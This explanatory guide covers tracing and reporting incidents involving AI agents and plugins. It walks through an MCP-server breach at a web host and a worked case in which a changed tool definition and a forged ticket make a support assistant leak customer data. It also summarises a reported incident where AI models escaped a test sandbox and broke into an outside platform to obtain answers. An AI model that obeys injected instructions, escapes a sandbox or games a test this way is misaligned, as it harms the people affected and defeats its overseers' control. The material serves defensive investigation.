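The duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. One stated reason is that technical standards were late. A system already in use on the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

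An assistant that answers questions about parcels is probably not high-risk. If the company used another AI tool to score its employees from the assistant's log, that tool could be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate workers. If the company had also built that tool under its own name, it might have the duties of both provider and deployer, because the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* include putting a system into service for one's own use.

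A company with these duties couldn't use the support assistant's 180-day limit, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. Storing four more days of entries would take less than half a gigabyte.

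## Tracing an incident to its source

An investigation usually begins with one harmful action, such as an email to the wrong person, and works backwards to its cause. The investigator then has to work forwards from the cause, because it may have harmed other people who haven't complained. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), on AI agents in cyber security, describes how investigators can link recorded events in a graph and follow it in either direction. A German web host had to trace events in both directions in November 2026, after an attacker got in through its MCP server.

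### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald hosts websites, mostly for web agencies and their clients. Its MCP server let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, its hosting control panel. The managing director, Robert Meyer, published an incident report on 7 November, and the company also published an FAQ. The timeline below combines the company's statements as relayed in David's *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026) and KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026).

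| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker tests a flaw in the MCP server for the first time |
| From 23 October | The attacker registers test accounts, behaves like a customer and tries simple injection attacks |
| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account, identifies the MCP server as the way in and switches it off |
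| 5 November | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker, disables mStudio logins and remote command-line access (SSH), and calls in outside forensic experts |
| 6 November | Mittwald has examined 56 compromised customer projects and finds no others |
| 7 November | mStudio and SSH return |
| Night to 12 November | Attackers exploit a flaw in the company's website; Mittwald takes it offline and disables mStudio and SSH again |
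| 13 November | Access returns, but the MCP server stays off |

The attacker read session tokens, which a service issues after a successful login and which let anyone holding them in without the password or second factor. Each token gave access to mStudio with its owner's rights, including every project the owner could reach, which for an agency can mean many clients' websites. According to Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt*, a blog post by another hosting firm, some projects had traces of someone retrieving files, databases or mailboxes.

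The attacker ran a first test on 21 October, exploited the flaw on 27 October, and went undetected for another eight days, which makes 14 days of activity in total. Mittwald treats all data from 27 October onward as compromised. That start date is right if the logs show that the test obtained nothing. An investigator who can't show that should start from 21 October.

Mittwald identified the entry point from the logs on the day it noticed the attacker. The figure of 56 is less certain, because it counts projects with traces, and repeated scans find only the kinds of traces they are set up to detect. When a thief opens a file with a stolen token, the log entry can look just like one for the owner.

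Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools. Meyer cites the speed of the attack as evidence, since in some cases only seconds passed between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports asking the company whether it could tell AI tools from conventional scripts and getting no immediate answer. KIberblick says Mittwald could not tell them apart, which goes further than Martin's report. The speed makes it unlikely that a person typed each step, but a conventional script could have been just as fast. The attacker's reactions to errors would be better evidence, because a model can try a different approach when a step fails, while a simple script repeats the same one.

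Martin also reports that it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. Other companies need to know, because a library flaw could affect them too. The MCP project had published five advisories for its TypeScript kit on 20 October, one day before the attacker's first test, and one of them described a flaw that could send one client's answers to another. The timing is suggestive but does not establish a connection. KIberblick covered both events without connecting them. Mittwald could settle the question by running the same exploit against a bare server built with the library alone. It had promised a detailed report for the week of 9 November, but the report had not appeared by the 13th.

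The attack on the night of 11–12 November used a different flaw, so keeping the MCP server off could not have prevented it. Mittwald said it found no sign of access to internal systems that time.

### Preserve, revoke, suspend

For a smaller example, suppose the support company's program for comparing tool definitions had crashed on 17 November and nobody had noticed. The mail sender's new definition of 23 November would then have reached the model unchecked, with its optional `cc` field and its sentence about copying in any account manager named in the conversation.

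On the morning of 25 November, a customer complains. She has received a reply about a parcel she never asked about. The reply contains her name, address and order, and was copied to someone she doesn't know at `j.weber@example.net`.

The company first pauses all scheduled deletion, then copies the audit log, the stored texts and the mail provider's delivery log to an account that only the investigators can open. Within the hour, it writes to the mail sender's publisher, the mail provider and the model provider to ask them to keep their records, because their scheduled deletions are still running.

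The administrator next revokes the tokens, but first exports the mail provider's records of the mail sender's token, such as when it was created and which network addresses used it, because revoking the token may delete them. If mail is still going to strangers, the administrator should revoke the token immediately, even if those records are lost.

Revoking a token doesn't cancel anything a thief has already obtained with it. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. But KIberblick reports that Mittwald's FAQ also told affected customers to look for SSH keys they didn't recognise and to replace the database and mail passwords stored in their projects.

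The company then suspends the plugin but doesn't update or uninstall it yet, because either could overwrite evidence. For a remote plugin, the investigator also saves the definition the server is currently offering, because the publisher might change it back within hours.

### Fix the time window

The window runs from the last moment when the company can show that everything was in order to the moment it stopped the harm. Here, it runs from the last successful comparison, on the morning of 17 November, to the suspension on the morning of the 25th. At 400 emails a day, those eight days contain 3,200 emails. An employee would need about 53 hours to read them at one minute each.

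The definition hash in each mail's log entry narrows the search. The hash changes from `7c1e…` to `b94a…` at 07:52 on 23 November. If the new definition caused the leak, the company has two days of mail to check, about 800 messages, which takes 13 hours.

The shorter window depends on an explanation that nobody has tested yet. If the cause turns out to be a ticket that would also have worked with the old definition, similar tickets could have succeeded weeks earlier, and even eight days would be too short. The investigator starts with the 800 and sets the rest aside in case they are needed.

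### Walk back from the mail

*SherAgent* (2026), a system for automating attack investigations, describes the usual way of working backwards. The investigator starts from one alert, finds the recorded events that led to it, and repeats the search from each of those. For the support company, the chain has five links:

1. The mail provider's delivery log lists two recipients, the customer and Weber. The provider's message number leads to the matching entry in the host application's log.

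2. In that entry, Weber's address is in the `cc` field of the model's request. The plugin therefore didn't add it after the call, as `postmark-mcp` did with its blind copies. An employee had approved the mail, but the company had designed its approval screen for three fields and the fourth wasn't on it.

3. The entry lists everything in the model's input: the order record, the late-parcel procedure and a message from employee 108. Only the employee's message contains Weber's address.

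4. A search of the stored tickets finds the same text in a ticket from the previous afternoon. The ticket hadn't fitted the form that the first session fills in, so the employee had pasted it into the assistant to get a draft. The host application had labelled the text as the employee's own.

5. The ticket arrived by ordinary email, and its technical headers show that it didn't come from the customer's mail provider. Someone had forged her address, and the employee had taken the matching address as proof of identity. One line reads, "Please keep my account manager, Jan Weber, informed", followed by the address.

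The fourth link depended on the stored text, because the wrong label pointed to an employee. It also helped that the clue was an email address, which the model copies exactly. If the model had paraphrased an instruction, a text search would have found nothing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a log that only lists events can record that an agent fetched a page and sent an email without recording where the email's recipient or text came from.

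At this point, the ticket appears to be the source of the leak. If a hurried investigator blamed the forger, reminded employees to check identities and turned the mail sender back on, the next ticket that named an account manager would cause another leak.

### Compare the versions

The call log fits two explanations equally well, because the entry would contain the same time, tool, addresses and result under both. The mail-sending plugin may always have had a `cc` field, and text in this ticket may have led the model to use it. Or the plugin may have changed, and the model may have been following a new instruction in it.

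The version history separates them by showing that the definition changed on the 23rd, and the stored texts show what changed. The investigator can then search a month of tickets for those in which the customer named an account manager, and group these tickets by the definition in use when the assistant replied.

| Definition in use | Tickets naming an account manager | Replies copied to that person |
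|---|---|---|
| Old, `7c1e…` | 12 | 0 |
| New, `b94a…` | 7 | 5 |

Four of the five copies went to people genuine customers had mentioned in passing, so the leak could happen without an attacker. Without the version history, the investigator might still have noticed that the copies began on the 23rd, but would not have known what had changed that morning.

Other changes on the same date could produce the same pattern, so the investigator also compares the standing instructions, the model version and the permissions across the window. None of them changed. The publisher may have altered the code on its servers along with the definition, and the company has no record of that.

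### List everyone affected

The investigator works forwards from the new definition, searching the 800 mails for any with an address in `cc`, and finds five customers. This search covers only harm visible in the model's requests. Version 3.3.0 could also have sent something by itself, so the investigator compares all 800 mails with the mail provider's delivery log and finds no extra recipients.

The five mails may contain other people's data. One was about a gift and included the gift recipient's home address, which brings the number of people on the list to six. The list needs a row for each person, with the data disclosed, who received it, when, and the log entry that proves it.

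Mittwald's list was harder to complete. The company emailed the customers who had used the MCP server, but many of them are agencies. The people whose data is in a project are often an agency's clients or those clients' own customers, and Mittwald can identify the project without knowing who these people are. It asked affected customers to inform the other users of their projects and gave agencies template texts. The law and the contracts determine who else must be told and how soon.

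### Test the explanation by replay

The investigator now believes that the new definition and the ticket together produced the leak, and can test this with a replay. The investigator rebuilds the model's input from the stored texts, runs the same version of the model on it with the same settings, and checks whether the model makes the same request. The investigator then changes one element and repeats the test.

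The plugins stay disconnected, and test software returns the logged results whenever the model requests a look-up. It records any attempt to send mail but doesn't send anything. A run counts as a leak if the model tries in any way to mail the record to Weber, even in a second mail that the host application would have blocked. Without this rule, the old definition would pass simply because it has no `cc` field.

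Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different requests, and one run of each version isn't enough. The investigator decides on 20 runs per version before starting, so that nobody can stop when the result looks convenient.

| Definition | Ticket | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| New | As received | 14 of 20 |
| Old | As received | 0 of 20 |
| New | Without the line about Weber | 0 of 20 |
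| New `cc` field, without the new sentence | As received | 3 of 20 |

The difference between the first two rows is very unlikely to be chance. If the definition made no difference, the 14 leaks would have been spread at random over the 40 runs. The probability that all 14 would fall among the 20 with the new definition is

C(20,14) / C(40,14) ≈ 1 / 600,000

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

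The result is much less informative about the exact leak rates. With 14 leaks in 20 runs, the true rate with the new definition could reasonably be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The old definition may also be unsafe, despite having no leaks in 20 runs. If it leaked 14% of the time, 20 clean runs would still happen about one time in 20. The investigator would need roughly 300 clean runs to show that the rate is likely below 1%.

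The three leaks in the last row suggest that the ticket can sometimes succeed once a `cc` field exists, even without the publisher's sentence. But if the field made no difference, all three leaks would still fall in that group about 12% of the time, so the investigator should run more tests before drawing a conclusion. Finding 15 leaks in 100 runs with the field and none in 100 runs without it would leave little doubt. In the meantime, the company should withhold the field as well as the sentence.

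These calculations account for chance but not for mistakes in rebuilding the input. If the first row had also been 0 of 20, the replay would have failed to reproduce the incident, and the other rows could not be used to trace its source. The replay could fail this way because a paragraph was missing from the input or because it ran on a newer model.

Asking the model why it copied Weber in is a poor substitute for replay. The model would probably give a plausible answer, such as that the customer had asked for it. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that checks whether the user's request or outside content caused a tool call, warns that attackers can easily manipulate a judgement based on plausibility. In this incident, the employee pasted the forged ticket because it was plausible.

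### How accurate automated tracing is

Researchers have tried to automate the tracing of incidents, with accuracy that depends heavily on the question. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to find the source of an injected instruction. The program starts from a known harmful call and uses the agent's written reasoning to connect each call to the text that prompted it. It marks the calls that go beyond the user's request and traces them to the outside content that prompted them.

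The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks hidden in five months of normal activity with 9,000 harmless tool calls. It found the exact log line where the hostile text entered in 94% of the attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, five earlier tracing methods had success rates between 40% and 76%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using a DeepSeek model to read the raw logs, had a success rate of 70%, and only about half the calls in the attack chains it reconstructed belonged there. A company that gives its log to a general-purpose agent should therefore expect a confident wrong answer fairly often.

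Even AgentTracer would probably have missed the source of the support company's leak. It searches the results of tool calls, but a tool definition isn't part of those results, and the employee had pasted the ticket into the request itself. The 94% figure also comes only from logs that contained a real injection. In a test on 100 harmless logs, the program marked 3.5% of legitimate steps as suspicious, but the researchers didn't run the full search on those logs, so it's unclear how often it would wrongly identify a harmless document as the source of an ordinary mistake.

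Finding the source of an ordinary mistake is harder. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark in which a model reads the record of a failed task and names the agent and the step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on it. On long records, which averaged 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. On short records, which averaged nine steps, the best model at naming the step was GPT-5.6 Terra, at 52%. Judging from the percentages, there were only 28 long records, so the 36% represents ten correct answers. Both models have since had successors.

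Incidents are easier to trace when the records include each component's inputs as well as its outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records of both. With these records, an automated investigator named the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With the outputs alone, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. They also re-examined the 184 cases in Who&When, which contains only outputs, and judged that in at least 21% nobody could reliably identify the cause. These results give operators a strong reason to log the model's input.

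When Chen and colleagues let their investigating program rerun the system from a suspected step, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose only from 30% to 33%. The gain is disappointing, but the program had to find the suspected steps itself, while the support company's replay tests one explanation that a person has already worked out from the version history.

Tracing is difficult partly because people also disagree about causes. The experts who labelled the 220 failures initially scored 0.72 for agreement on the component responsible and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their rule was to blame the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch an error and missed it, they blamed that component. This rule might attribute the support company's leak to the crashed comparison program rather than to the ticket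 or the publisher. That answer is defensible and helps in deciding what to repair, but it leaves out the forger, whom the customer will want to know about.

These tools are good enough to suggest where to look first. A person should confirm the suggestion against the log before the company acts on it.

### Where tracing stops

The company's evidence covers events only up to the mail sender's server. The company can prove that Weber's address was in the model's request, but not what version 3.3.0 did with the text of the 800 mails. Only the publisher's logs could show that, and the publisher has a stake in what they show. The investigator can ask the publisher for the log entries that match particular trace identifiers and for the time of each software release, then check these against the mail provider's records, which neither company controls.

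Plugins on the company's own machines can also act without leaving a log entry. AgentTracer doesn't trace code that changes files or contacts a server without a separate tool call, and Yao and colleagues suggest combining it with operating system records that show which program opened a file or a connection. An operator has to switch on this recording beforehand.

When people share an account, it is harder to tell who acted. All forty employees send from the support address with one token, so only the host application's record shows who requested each mail. If the provider lists more mails than the host application sent, somebody used the token elsewhere, and the investigator might have only a network address to go on. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged or share them between agents. Even if nobody steals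 a shared key, the receiving service's log can't show which agent used it.

In the Mittwald incident, the attacker used customers' own tokens. An investigator in that position has to distinguish the attacker's actions from the customers' by signs such as unfamiliar network addresses or steps only seconds apart. An attacker who works slowly through a local connection would leave few of these signs.

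The model provider's records may also be missing. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. In one of AgentTracer's tests, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers linked calls by chronological order instead of by the reasoning behind them. Providers also retire old models, and a replay on the successor tests a different system. The investigator should therefore run the replay in the first week, even if the cause is still disputed.

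Every method so far assumes that nobody has altered the log. Yao and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can alter it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that few report any protection against tampering. The support company can check its hash chain against the outside copies before relying on an entry.

No log can show what Weber did with the mail. The company can ask for it to be deleted, but it should assume that he, or whoever uses that address, has read and kept it.

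### A tracing drill

A company can find most of these gaps before an incident by staging one. Every three months, the support company sets up a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a test mailbox. An organiser causes a leak by submitting a hostile ticket, altering a tool definition, or having an employee type a wrong address. The investigator receives only the leaked mail and isn't told how the organiser caused the leak.

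The third kind matters because someone who expects an attack tends to find one. With three possible causes, a guess is right a third of the time, so one correct answer proves little. The chance of guessing four in a row correctly is only 1 in 81.

| Task | The drill succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Preserve the logs | A complete copy exists within 15 minutes, and its hash chain matches the outside copy |
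| Revoke the token | The next attempt to send mail fails |
| Identify the versions | The log gives the plugin, tool definition, standing instructions and model |
| Find the source | The investigator names the exact ticket, definition or employee action |
| List those affected | The list contains all six invented customers whose data leaked, and nobody else |
| Replay the request | The rebuilt input reproduces the leak on the same model version |
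| Obtain outside records | The mail sender's publisher finds the request by its trace identifier |

The organiser times each task and writes down where the investigator had to guess. In the company's first drill, the investigator takes four hours to find the source, because an employee pasted a ticket into the assistant and the log attributes the text to the employee. The publisher takes six days to answer and says it deletes its logs after seven days.

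The developers change the host application so that it compares pasted text with the open tickets and, when the text matches a ticket, copies that ticket's trust label to it. The support operations manager asks the publisher to keep its logs for 180 days and to name someone who will answer within one working day. The publisher agrees to keep the logs for 90 days, and the company records that limit in the mail sender's inventory entry.

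## Writing and sharing the incident report

Once the support company's investigator has traced the leak to the mail sender's new definition, other people need to know. Other customers of the mail sender's publisher may also be copying mail to strangers if they give their models the same definition. An incident report should let them recognise the fault in their own systems, find the component responsible and act.

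If the company writes that version 3.3.0 of the mail sender added a `cc` field, another customer can check for the fault in five minutes. They couldn't do that from a statement that "an issue with our AI assistant affected a small number of emails."

### The parts of a report

This is the company's short report on the leak, as it might stand a week later.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The assistant copied five support replies to people who should not have received them |
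| Harm | Personal data of six people disclosed, including home addresses; one reply went to an address given in a forged ticket |
| Systems and versions | Support assistant 2.13; standing instructions 40; the model's exact version |
| Plugin and content involved | Mail sender 3.3.0, tool `send_mail`, definition `b94a…`; tickets that named an account manager |
| Access held | A send-only token for the support address; read access to the order on each ticket |
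| Timeline | 17 November: the program that compares definitions crashes. 23 November, 07:52: the new definition comes into use. 24 November: the forged ticket arrives. 25 November: a customer complains; the company revokes the token and suspends the plugin |
| Cause and confidence | The new definition combined with the tickets: high confidence, because 14 of 20 replays leaked with it and none of 20 with the old one. An approval screen that didn't show `cc`: certain |
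| Repair | The host application withholds the new sentence and field, refuses calls that contain `cc` and shows every field for approval; an alarm sounds if the comparison program stops |
| Still unknown | What the publisher's servers did with the text of about 800 mails; who forged the ticket; whether the recipients kept copies |

The company attaches the full text of both definitions because a hash alone would help only readers who compute it in exactly the same way. A single extra space in the text changes the hash.

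The access entry shows readers how bad the incident could have been. If the token had covered the whole mailbox, the company would also have had to check whether anyone had read or deleted old mail.

Each cause has its own confidence level because the evidence for each differs. Anyone can see that the approval screen lacked a field, while the effect of the definition is inferred from replays. "Human error" would be a poor entry here because four of the five copies had nothing to do with the forged ticket that an employee pasted into the assistant.

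The last row keeps readers from taking a clean delivery log as proof that the publisher kept no copies.

Different readers need different versions. The publisher needs the trace identifiers so that it can search its logs. A public version leaves out the employee's number, the customers' details and the address in the forged ticket, which may belong to somebody innocent. The customer whose name the forger used gets a letter:

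> On 24 November someone wrote to us pretending to be you. Our reply, which contained your name, address and a recent order, also went to an email address we don't recognise. We have stopped the fault and asked for the email to be deleted, but you should assume that someone has read it. Please be careful with calls or messages that mention this order. You can reach the person handling this on the number below.

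### What counts as an AI incident

In its 2024 profile, NIST defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be:

- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
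- damage to property, communities or the environment.

The support company's leak qualifies if it breached data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. It can qualify even though the assistant followed its tool definition, because the definition of an incident covers the "use" of a model and doesn't require a malfunction.

NIST wrote at the time that "formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents". Public databases existed, but their maintainers decided case by case what to include, and some based this on the amount of media coverage. NIST suggested that organisations write guidelines for public incident reporting that say who is responsible for what. Governments and researchers have since built several reporting channels, though few have a place to record a plugin.

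### The OECD framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has designed a common form for reporting AI incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, one of them a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three schemes and added 19 to fill gaps.

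Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, as are the date and the steps to reproduce the incident. No criterion covers plugins or tools. The closest is an optional one about several AI systems interacting, but a plugin that sends mail isn't an AI system. The support company could therefore complete every mandatory field without naming the mail plugin.

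The form has so few mandatory fields because it is also for members of the public, who may not know which version of a chatbot gave them dangerous advice. Perset and colleagues let other reporting schemes make more criteria mandatory, and a form for operators should require at least the plugin's name, its version and the dates.

The framework also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. If the host application had refused the call with the `cc` field, the company could have reported a hazard, and the publisher's other customers could have learned just as much from the report.

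### A database entry tested

The OECD runs the AI Incidents Monitor, a public database that draws on news reports. One of its entries, *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes*, describes an attack through plugins. The table compares the entry's summary and explanation with the parts of the support company's report.

| Part | In the database entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | Attackers created lookalike MCP servers and malicious copies of code projects |
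| Harm | Stolen credentials and data, according to the summary; none so far, according to the explanation |
| Systems and versions | Missing |
| Plugin and content involved | "Lookalike" servers, without names or addresses |
| Access held | Missing |
| Timeline | Four months, without dates |
| Cause and confidence | AI agents' trust in the servers; no confidence level |
| Repair | Missing |
| Still unknown | Missing |

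An operator who reads this entry can't check whether its inventory contains any of the servers without first looking for their names in the underlying news articles. The contradiction about harm is probably a processing error. The database marks both texts as AI-generated, and the explanation also discusses the threat quantum computers pose to encryption, which suggests that the two texts summarise different articles.

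One entry can't show how common such gaps are. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that this monitor and the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, both lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. These databases are a poor source of warnings, but they are useful for following trends, such as which industries report the most privacy incidents.

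### Vulnerability identifiers

Operators get more usable warnings from the public vulnerability catalogue, which gives each flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. An entry normally lists the product and affected versions, so operators can automatically check it against an inventory of their software. Many flaws in MCP software already have CVE numbers, and malicious packages have their own identifiers, such as `MAL-2025-47604` for `postmark-mcp`.

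These identifiers describe flaws and packages, not incidents. A CVE entry doesn't normally list who was harmed or what access their plugins had, and somebody has to regard the problem as a vulnerability before it gets an entry. The mail sender's publisher might reasonably consider its sentence about account managers a feature, in which case the support company's report could be the only public warning.

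### What reports on agents should contain

A CVE entry may also leave out why an attack on an agent worked. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and mail. It let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

Ezell and colleagues tried to explain EchoLeak from public information. They established that Copilot's filters had missed both the hostile email and the outgoing data. They could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or had recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. The two explanations call for different fixes, so outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's was adequate.

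The researchers recommend dividing the evidence between the report and a store that investigators can consult on request.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant log extracts, without personal data | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components |
| System | Exact versions; settings that affect randomness; links to public documentation | Change logs, design documents and, for severe incidents, secure access to the same version |
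| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, data reached, login requirements | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, the instructions the agent received, errors |

Ezell and colleagues reserve for investigators the tool instructions that an agent received. But such instructions caused the support company's leak, so a report should include them whenever they changed shortly before the incident.

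EchoLeak is the framework's only full case study, and the researchers lacked the private evidence that their method requires. Chen and colleagues provide better support with experiments in which complete records made automated tracing more accurate.

Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the provider stores none of their prompts or answers by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this can prevent a full investigation. An operator with such an agreement has to keep the complete record itself, because nobody else will have one.

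### Who must tell whom

Most plugin incidents are data breaches or computer break-ins, so the older laws on these usually matter more than laws on AI. In the table, we assume the support company is in the EU.

| Who | Tells whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The data-protection authority | GDPR: within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Operator | The people affected | GDPR: without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
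| Operator | Publisher, registry, model provider | Usually voluntary |
| Publisher or model provider | The operator | GDPR: without undue delay, if it suffers a breach of data it handles for the operator; otherwise the contract |
| Publisher | Cyber-security authorities | Cyber Resilience Act: within 24 hours, if attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product the law covers |
| Registry | Companies that installed the plugin | Rarely a legal duty |

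The registry's row is a weak point. When `postmark-mcp` disappeared from npm, installed copies kept working, and a company that never checked the registry again would not have noticed the removal.

#### Data-breach law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts any unauthorised disclosure of personal data through a security failure as a breach, even if there was no attacker. The 72-hour limit for reporting a breach starts when the operator becomes aware of it. The support company becomes aware on the morning of Wednesday 25 November, when the customer complains, so the time runs out on Saturday morning. The investigator won't have finished the replays by then, but the GDPR lets a company report in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only when the risk is high, so operators should check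 which version is in force.

The six people face different risks. Four of the copies went to somebody the customer had mentioned, perhaps an accountant. But the forger impersonated a particular woman and may now have her home address. The company should treat her risk as high and phone her that day, without waiting to find out who Weber is.

Every US state has a breach-notification law, but most of these laws cover only particular kinds of data, such as a name combined with a Social Security or bank account number. Few would apply if a plugin leaked a customer's name, address and parcel order, though many more would apply if it exposed customers' passwords.

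#### Cyber-security law

The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services. These organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The support company may fall outside the directive even if the publishers of its plugins are covered.

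The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces guidance for manufacturers and developers of all sizes. The Act is likely to cover a company that sells a plugin for customers to install, but generally not a volunteer who gives one away. A purely remote service may fall under NIS2 instead.

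### The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

When a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident, Article 73 of the EU AI Act obliges its provider to notify the authorities of the country where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law that protects individuals' interests. The first report may be incomplete.

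Providers must also investigate, but they must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A provider that hurried to update a faulty plugin could break this rule and destroy its own evidence.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that Article 73's reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, together with most of the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on the same postponed dates as the logging duties, in December 2027 and August 2028, so the reporting duty applies to almost nothing until then. A provider whose system will count as high-risk has good reason to use the time to prepare, since the law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

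The European Commission has drafted a form for reporting serious AI incidents and invited comments on it (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In the draft guidance, the Commission aims to align with the OECD's framework where possible (European Commission, 2025). If the final form follows the OECD's criteria closely, providers will have to describe the plugin in a free-text field.

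The support assistant is probably not high-risk, so its leak would fall outside Article 73 even in 2028. If a plugin exposed job applicants' files in an AI screening tool, Article 73 might apply, because serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and apply their strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

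Neither law would normally cover a company that only connects plugins to somebody else's model. Even for a frontier developer, the reporting threshold is high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that both laws and a similar one in Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

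Arnold and Llerena tested the definition on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena conclude that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report this. The leak of six addresses is much less serious, so it certainly would not meet the definition.

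EU law reached further because the AI Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the EU's AI Office. They argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### How much to disclose

#### Liability

A company's lawyer may want the report to contain as little as possible. If the support company writes that its approval screen did not show the `cc` field, a customer who sues can quote that sentence. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's form for providers of the most powerful models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it.

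Staying silent about an incident protects a company less than it seems to, because a court may order the company to produce logs that contain the same facts, and missing a mandatory reporting deadline adds a second offence. The company can have a lawyer check the report for statements about legal fault, such as "we were negligent", but the lawyer shouldn't remove the explanation of what caused the incident.

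#### Help to attackers

The report on the leak shows anyone how to get a copy of a customer's mail from any company that uses version 3.3.0 of the mail sender. The support company therefore sends the report to the publisher first and says it intends to make it public two weeks later.

The company can immediately publish details that help defenders far more than attackers, such as the version number and definition hash, which let other customers check whether they are exposed. Vercel did something similar in April when it published the identifier of the compromised application before it had finished investigating. Waiting for a fix before publishing anything would leave other customers exposed to attackers who have already found the fault.

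#### Shared learning

An incident report helps other operators but burdens the company that writes it. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. They suggest letting companies submit anonymous or combined reports and, in an emergency, send a brief notice first and the details later. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, and standardizing what the mandatory ones contain.

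*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and considers near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are the easiest incidents for an operator to share, because there is no victim to notify and little liability. Each time the support company refuses a definition change, it could send the publisher the change and the reason for refusing it, which would take a few minutes.

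A company that finds a fault in a plugin has strong reason to tell the publisher and its other customers, because they can repair it. A press release matters less, unless the company has no other way to reach the people affected.

### Contract terms

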